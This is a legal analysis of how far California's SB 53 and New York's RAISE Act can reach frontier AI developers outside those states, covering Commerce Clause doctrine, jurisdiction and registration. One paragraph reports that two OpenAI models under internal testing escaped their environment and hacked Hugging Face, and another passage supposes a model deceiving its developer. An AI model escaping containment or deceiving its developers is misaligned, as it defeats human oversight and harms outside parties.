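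The whistleblower rules are easier to tie to a place, because employees usually have a place of work. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting serious dangers, or use contracts to silence them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators removed contractors from this protection in the September 2025 amendments, although Baker Botts and the Future of Privacy Forum both wrote that contractors have it.

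### How a California court would supply a limit

SB 53 states no geographic limit, so any limit would most likely come from the presumption against extraterritorial application. In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's workers' compensation law to an injury in Alaska. But it also said that courts could infer a wider reach from a law's purpose, subject matter or history, even without explicit wording. The omission therefore makes it harder for the Attorney General to apply SB 53 outside California, but may not prevent it.

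The presumption does not exempt conduct inside California from state law merely because the people affected live elsewhere. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems v. Superior Court* (1999), the court let investors from other states sue under California's securities law over alleged market manipulation because the alleged conduct took place in California. By the same reasoning, a San Francisco developer could not escape SB 53 by selling only to foreign customers.

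*Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011) shows that the court may apply California law to only part of a company's conduct. Oracle, which then had its headquarters in California, had not paid overtime to some instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona. The court applied California's overtime law to the full days they had worked in California. It would not apply the state's unfair competition law to their work in other states, even though Oracle had decided at its headquarters not to pay them overtime.

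In two airline cases from 2020, *Ward v. United Airlines* and *Oman v. Delta Air Lines*, the court asked what connection to California each provision of the labour laws required. A rule about the contents of pay statements protected flight crews based in California, even if they worked mostly elsewhere and their employer was headquartered in Chicago. A court that took this approach to SB 53 would decide what connection to California each duty required and would not have to set one boundary for the whole act.

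The Attorney General could argue that the law's purpose requires a broad reading, because a model running on a server in Texas can attack a hospital in Fresno and the provisions on internal use show that legislators were worried about unreleased models. But legislators could easily have said so if they wanted to cover laboratories in Texas, and a court would have reason to prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional dispute. SB 53 most likely covers frontier work done in California and models offered to people there. There is some doubt about how much it also covers the internal conduct of out-of-state developers who offer those models.

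Personal jurisdiction is a separate limit. Under *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a company's home state, usually where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, can hear almost any claim against it. Other states normally need a claim connected to what the company does there. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that California's courts could not hear claims from patients who had bought and taken a drug in other states, although the manufacturer also sold plenty of it in California. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Court held that Montana's courts could hear a claim over a crash in the state because Ford sold and serviced the same model there, even though it had first sold that particular car elsewhere.

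### A developer in Texas

Suppose a company in Austin trained a frontier model in Texas and had revenue of $2 billion last year. It is a large frontier developer under SB 53's definitions, and on a literal reading it owes California every duty its activities trigger. The table shows the likely results if a court applies the presumption.

| Duty | It sells subscriptions to Californians | It uses the model only internally in Texas | It has withdrawn from California |
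|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Follow the framework in Texas | Probably, for the model it sells in California | Probably not | No |
| Publish a report at deployment | Yes | No, because it has not deployed the model | No |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Uncertain | Probably not | No |
| Report incidents | Yes, if connected to its Californian service | Probably not | No |
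| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for staff working in California | No, if all its staff are in Texas | No |

If the company sells subscriptions to Californians, it is acting in California, and a suit over the model it sells there would be related to those sales. Requiring a report on that model resembles setting a condition for selling pork. Applying the framework rules is harder to justify when the company publishes a promise to guard its model weights and then neglects security in Austin. The neglect happens in Texas, but California can argue that the promise helped sell the product to its residents. That argument would not work for a second model that the company never offered in California. The whistleblower rules would cover a safety researcher working from Oakland but probably not the company's Austin staff.

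If the company uses the model only internally in Texas, the use, the risk assessments and the employees are all in Texas. The company would send summaries of the assessments to California, but that can't be enough of a connection, because a state could then regulate anyone in the world by requiring them to send it documents.

The case gets harder if the company also sells ordinary accounting software in California. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for the American Innovators Network, argues that having some business or a few employees in a state may not justify regulating a company's AI work elsewhere if that work has only minimal effects in the state. Its main example is *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law requiring sellers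 to pay artists a resale royalty, because that part applied to sales in other states. That ruling came before *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, and it is uncertain how much of its reasoning survives. A dangerous model might also have far more consequences for people in Los Angeles than a royalty on a painting sold in New York. If the Attorney General could prove such a danger, the effects in California would be the best argument for regulating the internal model.

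In the third version, the company **has withdrawn from California**. It has closed its accounts there, blocked Californian users and kept selling in the other 49 states. It still fits SB 53's wording because it has trained a model. A court would almost certainly use the presumption to exclude what the company did after leaving. California's courts would probably also lack jurisdiction over the company, though they could still hear a case about violations from before it left.

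It matters constitutionally whether the company can avoid the law by leaving the California market. Justice Gorsuch counted leaving among the pork producers' options, and Arnold & Porter thinks the best candidates for a *Pike* challenge include laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving. Read literally, SB 53 would still apply to a company that left, so California itself has a reason to argue for a narrower reading.

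### The appellate lawyers' objections

The most specific Commerce Clause criticism of SB 53 comes from a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion among the appellate lawyers Allon Kedem, Paul Mezzina and William Jay. The firm published it while New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature. The host, Matt Perault, pointed out that California's law has no provision limiting it to development or deployment in the state, and asked which parts of the new state laws were vulnerable.

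Jay read more than one of the laws as barring a company from deploying its model anywhere, even outside the state, until it has filed disclosures with the state. He conceded that the burden might be small and that a court weighing it against the benefits might not see "a huge obstacle". But he objected in principle to requiring a company to get New York's or California's permission to trade in a national or international market.

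This objection is partly right about SB 53. If a court reads "deploy" literally, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model anywhere. But the developer publishes the report on its own website, can do so on the day of release, and does not have to file it with California or wait for anyone's approval. If a court reads "deploy" to mean deployment in California, a release elsewhere does not require a report, and the objection no longer applies.

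Kedem said that when a statute doesn't state its geographic reach, a state's courts may limit it to products deployed, used or sold in the state to avoid constitutional problems. He was less comfortable with a law that uses a company's registration or employees in the state as grounds for regulating its conduct elsewhere. A "doing business" clause would therefore have made SB 53's coverage clearer but would not have removed every constitutional objection.

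Mezzina drew a distinction that is potentially more damaging. He imagined a version of California's pork law that made it illegal to raise pigs inhumanely anywhere if the pork later reached California, instead of prohibiting a sale in the state. The effect on an Iowa farmer might be the same, but he thought this version would raise serious questions because it regulates the farming itself. SB 53 is in some respects closer to this imagined law. It requires developers to write a framework and penalises them for not following it, wherever the failure happens, rather than prohibiting California sales of models that lack one.

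This difference in form would probably not defeat the whole law. According to figures from the governor's office cited by Morrison Foerster, 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California, and the state can regulate their work there without regulating activity outside its borders. A facial challenge would have to show that the law is invalid in all or most of its applications. SB 53 also has a severability clause, as SB 1047 did. The Austin company would do better to challenge a particular duty as it applies to particular work in Texas.

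Jay added that such a company could invoke the Due Process Clause, which stops a state from punishing conduct with which it has no valid connection. He gave the example of Idaho fining a traveller from Virginia for what he ate and drank in England. The developer that has withdrawn from California is in the position most similar to that traveller's.

Mezzina expected courts to ask whether a developer had directed its conduct toward the regulating state. He recalled CNN's challenge to a California law requiring captions on its online videos. The law's defenders answered that CNN could detect Californian visitors and caption the videos only for them. A company selling subscriptions can sort its customers in the same way. Kedem noted that the developer of an open-weight model may not be able to, because other people can copy the model and redeploy it anywhere.

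### What legislators and supporters answered

Supporters had little reason to answer these arguments while the bill was before the legislature, because its main business opponents raised other objections. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the revenue threshold, the risk to trade secrets and a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies have 60 days to correct violations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed long extracts from the letter, which contain no Commerce Clause argument.

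The groups also complained that by concentrating on large companies, the bill would overlook smaller developers of powerful models, and they gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This complaint assumed that the bill could cover a developer in China, because otherwise the developer's revenue would hardly matter.

The committee's analysis describes who would have to comply in terms of computing power and revenue, and does not discuss location or the Commerce Clause. In the same document, Wiener lists the bill's requirements and argues that safety need not stifle success, but does not repeat his 2024 claim about companies doing business in California. A court would find little evidence in the analysis or Wiener's statement that the legislature meant to regulate developers in other states.

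California's best reply comes from lawyers advising the other side. Kedem suggests that courts could read a limit into the law, and Arnold & Porter accept that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders, even if the law also changes behaviour elsewhere. Baker Botts foresaw possible litigation over interstate commerce, but from many states passing their own requirements rather than from SB 53 alone.

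### From safety duties to disclosure

Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 left out SB 1047's rules for data centres, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a dangerous model, which were the hardest provisions to defend. California could not use SB 53 to take a product away from customers in Ohio. Legislators narrowed SB 53 further before passing it, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

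A developer can publish one framework and one report for the whole country without building a separate model for California, which considerably weakens a *Pike* claim. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise practices it and many other frontier companies already followed, and the legislature made a similar finding in the act. A challenger would have trouble presenting such practices as a severe burden on interstate commerce.

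SB 53's light touch could also help its challengers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Challengers could cite this as evidence that the law's benefits are small, though under *Pike* a modest benefit may be enough to justify a modest burden.

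SB 53's focus on disclosure helps California less against the extraterritoriality objection, which concerns where the regulated conduct happens rather than how much compliance costs. Requiring a Texas company to describe its safety work is milder than requiring it to change that work, but both requirements apply to a company in Texas. SB 53 also goes beyond disclosure by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California can reply that it is only holding companies to their published promises, much as consumer protection law does. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 requires large developers to make those promises.

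Proposals to strengthen SB 53 could bring back some of SB 1047's difficulties. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, though SB 53 did not require it to. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. California could impose this on OpenAI without much constitutional difficulty because the company is based in San Francisco. But the developer in Austin would have to follow California's rules when monitoring its experiments in Texas. The hack would help California defend those rules, since it showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

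California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If such a law used SB 53's definition of developers, which does not mention California, a company training models in another state would have a much stronger extraterritoriality claim against it than against a duty to publish a report.

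## The RAISE Act and models developed, deployed or operating in New York

New York's legislature included a kind of territorial limit that California's did not. Both the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act and the amended act cover only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Opponents argued in 2025 that the clause would still cover developers who had never dealt with anyone in New York. The amendment removed several other provisions they disliked but did not change the clause.

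### The text of June 2025

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed all its duties on "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Developers had to calculate that cost at average American cloud computing prices, so a company with its own machines could not use a lower figure.

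Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy the model if doing so would still create such a risk.

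To "deploy" a model meant using it or making it foreseeably available to others, with exceptions for training and testing. A company could therefore deploy a model without releasing it. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a penalty, but nobody else could sue under the act.

The territorial clause, in a separate section on scope, limited which models the act covered, but it did not limit the duties to what developers did in New York. If a company had developed part of a model in Manhattan, the ban on dangerous releases would, on a literal reading, have applied to releasing that model in Japan.

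### What a16z argued in September 2025

Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of a16z published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* on 2 September 2025, while the bill was waiting for Governor Hochul's decision. They acknowledged the territorial clause but thought it would do little to protect developers outside the state. A developer might do all its training elsewhere and never sign a contract with a New York company, but if another company used its model to offer a service in New York, the model would be "deployed" there and the original developer could be liable.

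This is a fair reading of the clause, which doesn't say who must deploy the model. The problem is worst for open-weight models because anyone can download them. Perault and Ramaswamy pointed out that even a developer who prohibited use in New York might be liable, since users could easily get around the prohibition. They also thought restricting use by state might raise problems under consumer protection and antitrust law.

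However, they went too far in saying that such state proposals would compel every open-source developer to comply. The RAISE Act covered only developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing. The bill counted some cheaper models as frontier models if a developer made them by "distillation", which means using a larger model to train a smaller one. But a start-up that spent $6 million on a distilled model would have had no duties, because its total spending would have been far below $100 million.

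They also objected to the $100 million threshold. It counted training costs wherever they were incurred, so a company that wanted to stay below it would have had to change its business outside New York. They were right about that, but the threshold only determined which companies were big enough for the state to regulate. A company that crossed it still had no duties under the act unless one of its models had a connection to New York.

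Perault and Ramaswamy also objected that the disclosure rules would have required a company in Seattle or Austin to publish information about safety practices that its staff designed and carried out outside New York. The same objection applies to SB 53. A better-written territorial clause would not fully answer it, because a company that sells a model in New York will often have done the safety work somewhere else.

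Their most worrying example was a developer in Washington State that could not release an open-source model because of a lawsuit in New York. In the example, the plaintiff argues that another company created an unreasonable risk of critical harm by deploying the model in New York. This overstates how easily a lawsuit could have blocked the release. Only the attorney general could have sued, and she would have had to persuade a judge that the developer's own deployment created the risk.

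Still, a16z had a good argument against the June text on open-weight models. A judge can order a company that sells access to a model to block its New York customers, but nobody can publish a model's weights online and reliably keep them out of one state. An order protecting New Yorkers from an open-weight model would in practice have stopped its release everywhere. The Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* had a similar defect, because it let an Illinois official hold up a takeover offer across the country.

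### The text that replaced it

Hochul objected to the June text for a different reason, writing in her signing memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to City & State New York (2025), she opened negotiations by proposing a near copy of SB 53, which legislative leaders then strengthened. The final version kept parts of the June text, including the territorial clause.

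| | June 2025 text | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a distilled version costing more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned | No ban |
| Documents due at release | Protocol, also sent to two state agencies | Report on the developer's website |
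| Attorney general's remedies | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; injunctions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration and fees | None | Required of large frontier developers |
| University exemption | Accredited institutions anywhere | Accredited institutions in New York |
| Territorial clause | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same |

The amended act, as the New York State Senate published it, has territorial language in two sections. Section 1425 sets the act's scope, and section 1428 contains the registration and cost-sharing rule for large frontier developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

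Under section 1422, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that the incident happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that it did. The amended act covers a narrower range of incidents than the June text, under which a theft of model weights could be reportable if it demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. A theft must now result in death or bodily injury, unless the incident qualifies in some other way. The regulator may also accept a federal reporting rule as equivalent, which lets a developer follow that rule and send New York a copy of each report.

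Section 1427 lets the attorney general seek penalties only from large frontier developers. They can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making misleading statements about safety, or not following their own safety frameworks. A smaller developer must still report incidents, but the attorney general cannot use this section to fine it if it doesn't.

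These changes largely remove the objection about stopping a release nationwide. The amended act does not ban dangerous releases, and section 1427 does not mention injunctions. The attorney general might still get an injunction under New York's Executive Law, which allows her to act against repeated or persistent illegality in business, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws. But the most likely order would require a developer to file or publish a document, which it could do without withdrawing its model.

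The amendment also addresses much of appellate lawyer William Jay's complaint that a company should not need a state's permission to trade nationally. The June text required a large developer to send its protocol to New York before deploying a covered model, but did not specify where the deployment had to occur. Developers now publish their transparency reports themselves, and section 1428 restricts only what they do in New York.

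The complaint about the threshold can still be made, though the new test counts worldwide revenue instead of worldwide computing costs. The new test is no more of an obstacle for New York than the old one. The objections to the territorial clause and to disclosures about work in other states also remain, but smaller penalties and a shorter list of reportable incidents make the consequences milder.

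### What the territorial clause covers

The act does not define "developed". Training a model on computers in Buffalo would surely count, and so would designing the training in Manhattan, even if the computers were in Oregon. Testing alone probably would not, because the definition of "deploy" refers to "developing or evaluating" a model, which suggests that the legislature saw evaluation as separate from development. If so, a developer could hire a safety tester in Brooklyn without bringing its model under the act.

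The act defines "deployed" by reference to making a model available to a third party. Selling subscriptions to New Yorkers would count as deploying a model in New York. It is less clear whether posting a model's weights on a public website, where people in New York can download them, would also count. A court could decide that the developer made the weights available where it uploaded them, or everywhere that someone could download them.

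"Operating" has no definition either. It might refer to the location of the computers running the model or of the people using it. The word expands the act's coverage most when a company uses a model only internally, because the amended definition of "deploy" no longer includes a developer's own use. An unreleased model running in a New York data centre would be operating in the state without being deployed there. If the location of a model's effects also counted, the act could cover a model because a Texan sent an AI agent built on it to browse a New York company's website, though a court would probably want a closer connection to the state.

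The phrase "in whole or in part" extends the clause considerably. It could grammatically apply to "operating" alone, but section 1428 uses the same phrase after a list of all three activities, so it probably applies to each of them. The clause covers a model that a company developed mostly in California and partly in New York, as well as a model that serves customers around the world if some of them are in New York.

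Section 1425 thus limits which models the act covers, while section 1428 limits what a developer may do in New York. The difference matters when a model already in use in Albany causes an incident in Tokyo. The model meets section 1425 because it operates partly in New York, and section 1422 requires the developer to report "any" critical safety incident involving it. Read literally, the act requires the developer to report the Tokyo incident to New York.

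New York's courts might read the duty more narrowly, because they too apply the presumption against extraterritorial application. In *Goshen v. Mutual Life Insurance Co. of New York* (2002), the state's highest court refused to let a man who had bought insurance in Florida sue under New York's consumer protection law. The company had allegedly devised the deceptive scheme in New York, but the court reasoned that the deception itself took place in Florida. Like the consumer protection law, the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, but its reference to models operating "in part" in New York makes a similarly narrow reading harder to justify.

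New York also has a good reason to want the report from Tokyo, because a model that deceives its developer there may do the same in Albany. This is a better justification than California had for its pork law, since Californians learn nothing about the pork they buy from how farmers keep pigs for sale in Texas. The justification is weaker if the Tokyo version has different safeguards or someone else has modified it.

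The clause makes the RAISE Act easier to defend than SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* draws the same contrast. Under section 1425, a company that keeps a model entirely out of New York does not have to cover it in the safety framework that the state requires. The clause makes much less difference for a model that a company sells nationwide.

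### The developer in Washington State

A hypothetical case can help show how the amended act would apply to the kind of developer a16z had in mind. A company in Seattle trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes the weights online. It has no office or customers in New York. A company in Brooklyn downloads the model and uses it to run a customer service business for New York shops.

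Section 1425 is satisfied because the model now operates in New York, but the Brooklyn company has few duties because it is not a frontier developer. To become one, it would need to use more than 10^26 operations itself, and adapting the model for customer service would take far less. The duties fall on the company in Seattle, as a16z predicted.

The Seattle company must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. If nobody in New York uses the model until the Brooklyn company starts its service six months later, the deadline for the report will already have passed, and the developer might not have known at release that the act would ever apply. Counting online publication of the weights as deployment in New York would avoid this problem, but the act would then cover nearly every open-weight frontier model from the day of its release.

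If the Brooklyn company's version causes a critical safety incident, the Seattle company must report it, but only once it knows enough to reasonably believe the incident happened. Governor Hochul seems to have expected some original developers to report on versions they did not control. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), her memorandum said that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of what it knew. The amended act does not include that statement.

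The duty to register in section 1428, by contrast, applies only when the large developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in New York, so the Brooklyn company's service is not enough to trigger it. The state would have to show that the Seattle company deployed the model in New York by publishing it online.

The Seattle company's duties also depend on its revenue. If its revenue is $50 million, it must produce only a basic transparency report and incident reports, and the attorney general cannot fine it under section 1427. This is much better for the start-ups that a16z wanted to protect, because some of them could have crossed the old $100 million computing threshold with investors' money. If the company's revenue is $2 billion, it must also have a safety framework and can face penalties for not following it.

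New York might be unable to enforce even these duties in its own courts. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-cutting machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over the machine's British manufacturer, which had sold its products through an American distributor and had not specifically sought customers in New Jersey. The Seattle company has an even weaker connection to New York, since it did not choose the Brooklyn company as a distributor. But if it also sold New Yorkers its own hosted version of the model, New York's courts would probably have jurisdiction over it for claims about that model.

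The Seattle company has a better Commerce Clause argument than the pork producers had in *Ross*, because New York is imposing duties on it for a service that someone else offered. New York could have followed California's pork law more closely by prohibiting companies from using a frontier model in the state unless its developer had published a safety report. The Brooklyn company would then have been responsible for its own choice of model, but it might have had to give up a useful one because the developer hadn't published a report.

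A court could avoid the problem by reading "deployed" and "operating" to refer only to what the developer does itself. Section 1425 doesn't say this, but the legislature did focus on the developer's own activities in section 1428. The state can also use that comparison to argue that the legislature would have used the same wording in section 1425 if it had meant the same thing.

### Registration and the regulator's costs

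Under section 1428, a large frontier developer must file a statement disclosing the names it does business under, its headquarters address, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if important information changes. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the regulator can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file, and can collect any unpaid share of the costs.

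The Supreme Court has considered similar registration duties for other businesses. In *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), a Tennessee cotton merchant bought a crop from a Mississippi farmer without registering to do business in Mississippi. The Court held that the purchase was part of interstate commerce, so Mississippi could not refuse to enforce the contract because the merchant had not registered. But in *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Sav-On-Drugs* (1961), the Court let New Jersey require an Indiana drug company to register because the company had an office and salespeople promoting its products in New Jersey.

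A developer with researchers or a sales office in New York is in a similar position to Eli Lilly. A developer that only sells online subscriptions from another state could try to rely on *Allenberg*. The comparison is imperfect because Mississippi had barred the merchant from its courts, while New York requires a form and a payment as part of a specific safety law. Section 1428 does not expressly allow the regulator to reject a developer's application to operate.

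The cost-sharing rule could cause more trouble, because the act does not say how to calculate each developer's "pro rata" share. The regulator could divide its expenses equally, by total revenue or by revenue from New York. In *American Trucking Associations v. Michigan Public Service Commission* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld a flat annual fee of $100 on trucks that carried goods between points within Michigan, stressing that the state charged it only for activity within its borders. A New York charge based on worldwide revenue would be harder to defend, especially if other states also charged companies on the same revenue. A charge based on New York revenue would largely avoid that objection, though the publisher of a free open-weight model might then pay nothing.

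### The exemption for New York universities

The RAISE Act may also have a discrimination problem that SB 53 does not. Section 1426 exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York State" to the extent they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium for New York research institutions. If Columbia and Stanford each trained a frontier model for research and made it available in New York, only Columbia would be exempt.

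Stanford's revenue is well above $500 million, so it would be a large frontier developer and would have to register and pay a share of New York's costs, even though it is a university.

Courts judge laws that discriminate against interstate commerce much more strictly than laws that burden it in other ways, and the rule against discrimination also protects non-profit organisations. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine property tax rule that treated charities less favourably if they served mainly people from other states. A state can save a discriminatory law only by showing that the law serves a legitimate purpose that a neutral law could not. That would be difficult for New York, because the June 2025 text exempted accredited colleges and universities wherever they were located.

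New York could defend part of the exemption with *United Haulers Association v. Oneida-Herkimer Solid Waste Management Authority* (2007), in which the Court allowed two New York counties to direct all local rubbish to a publicly owned facility. Courts give states more freedom to favour their own public bodies than to favour local private ones. This argument might protect the exemption for the State University of New York and perhaps Empire AI, but probably not for Columbia, which is private.

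The argument would have little practical effect for now. Few if any universities can afford to train a model on this scale. A commercial developer would struggle to show that the exemption helped a competitor, because it covers only academic research. If a university won such a case, the act's severability clause would help the state keep the rest of the law in force. The court could strike down the exemption or extend it to universities elsewhere.

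Neither a16z nor Morrison Foerster makes the discrimination argument in its commentary. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that the rule against discrimination had limited significance for recent AI bills, but at the time the RAISE Act's exemption covered universities everywhere. Morrison Foerster's account of the amended act mentions an exemption for universities, but not that they must be in New York.

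### How the sponsors and the governor defended the law

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the act's sponsors, presented it as a basic safety measure. When the Senate passed the June text, Gounardes (2025) compared powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags, and said New Yorkers did not want technology to put their health and safety at risk. The car comparison fits the theory that a state may set conditions for products its residents use. It fits the amended act less well, because the act mostly requires developers to disclose and follow their own safety practices rather than meet a product standard. Opponents could add that the federal government now sets safety standards for new cars.

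At the signing in December 2025, Gounardes said the law showed innovation and safety did not have to be at odds. *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI* also quotes Bores, who called the law a victory in "what will soon be a national fight" to protect Americans from AI's harms. A challenger might quote Bores as evidence that New York wanted to regulate the whole country, but this would be weak evidence, because a legislator can hope a state law will influence national policy without claiming power over other states. Still, a court applying *Pike* would look for benefits to New York, so the state would do better to rely on what Gounardes said about New Yorkers.

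Hochul responded to complaints about conflicting state laws by bringing New York's law closer to California's. She called the result a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI With Transparency & Reporting Rules*. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, agreed that this would reduce the patchwork of state policies and make expectations clearer. The two laws still differ, and Pozza and colleagues describe parts of New York's final text as a "marked departure" from California's.

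Agreement between the two states makes compliance easier but does not settle whether either has exceeded its territorial power. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the two states as setting "de facto safety rules" for the country's frontier AI companies. Opponents object to states setting rules for the whole country, even when those rules are consistent. In September 2026, a White House official told Newsday that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy", and Hochul's spokesperson replied that the governor would use every available tool to keep New Yorkers safe (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

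### Implementation in late 2026

The new regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services. On 21 September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who became deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), department staff were already working on the law, and DIGIT planned to hire more people over the following weeks and months.

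DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office does not appear to have issued regulations yet. Section 1429 allows it to make rules to carry out the act. Those rules could explain how the office will divide its costs and when it considers an open-weight model deployed in New York. A court would not have to accept the office's interpretation, but a narrow one could spare the state a lawsuit by a developer with few connections to New York.

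Section 1429 also lets DIGIT consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so the burden on developers could grow without another legislative vote. Hochul has said she will look for ways to build on the law, and Spangler reports that she mentioned an AI "kill switch" as one safeguard the state could investigate. Requiring developers to be able to shut down a model would bring back part of the dispute over the June text, particularly if New York could order a developer to shut a model down for customers in other states.

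Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, along with work on chatbots and AI-generated intimate images. Its head is Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. James (2026) explained in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* that the unit is part of that division and will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology.

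The attorney general cannot enforce the act's new duties before January, but companies already have to decide whether the act covers them because of the registration deadline. DIGIT must publish a list of large developers that have filed. If the list includes a company that has no office or paying customers in New York and only publishes open weights, that company will have accepted the broad reading of "deploy" that a16z warned about.

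## Court rulings on climate disclosure and drug price laws

Two cases decided since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* involve laws that resemble the AI statutes more closely than California's pork law does. A federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed a claim that California was regulating other states by making large companies publish climate information. A federal appeals court stopped Minnesota from controlling the prices that drug manufacturers charge in other states.

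### California's climate disclosure laws

Governor Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report each year their own greenhouse gas emissions, emissions from the energy they buy and, from 2027, emissions by their suppliers and customers. SB 261 covers companies with revenue above $500 million, the same figure that SB 53 uses for large frontier developers. Every two years, they must publish a report on their websites about their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing about them.

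Both laws apply only to a company that "does business in California". SB 253 also makes companies count their own emissions and those from purchased energy "regardless of location". SB 1047 neither specified a company's connection to California nor said that its duties extended to what the company did elsewhere. Because SB 253 does both, a court would have no reason to presume that the legislature meant to exclude emissions from a company's factory in Ohio.

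The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024. A year later, Judge Otis Wright of the Central District of California dismissed their extraterritoriality claim in *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that it was too early to challenge SB 253 because the law directed the California Air Resources Board to write the regulations that would make companies report, and the board had not yet done so. Wright thought the regulations might affect how heavily the law burdened interstate commerce.

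SB 261 placed its duties directly on companies, so Wright considered the claim against it. The groups argued that California had imposed costs on businesses nationwide to keep its own businesses from being at a disadvantage. Wright answered that the law treated Californian and out-of-state companies alike, and that the complaint never alleged a discriminatory purpose. He added that SB 261 did not fix prices in other states, make those states adopt California's standards or regulate transactions wholly outside California.

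The claim also failed under *Pike*. The groups had alleged that the reports would be expensive and would expose companies to political and economic pressure. They also complained that the law covered out-of-state companies that did little business in California but not Californian companies just below the revenue threshold. Wright held that higher compliance costs alone are not a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and that the groups had not explained how the other effects burdened it. He therefore did not need to weigh the law's benefits.

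Wright gave the groups 21 days to add facts showing a heavier burden, but the case continued without that claim. Only a First Amendment challenge remained by the time they appealed, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025). On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that SB 261 and the rules in SB 253 on suppliers' and customers' emissions probably violate the First Amendment, but that California may require the other emissions reports. The district court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without those rules.

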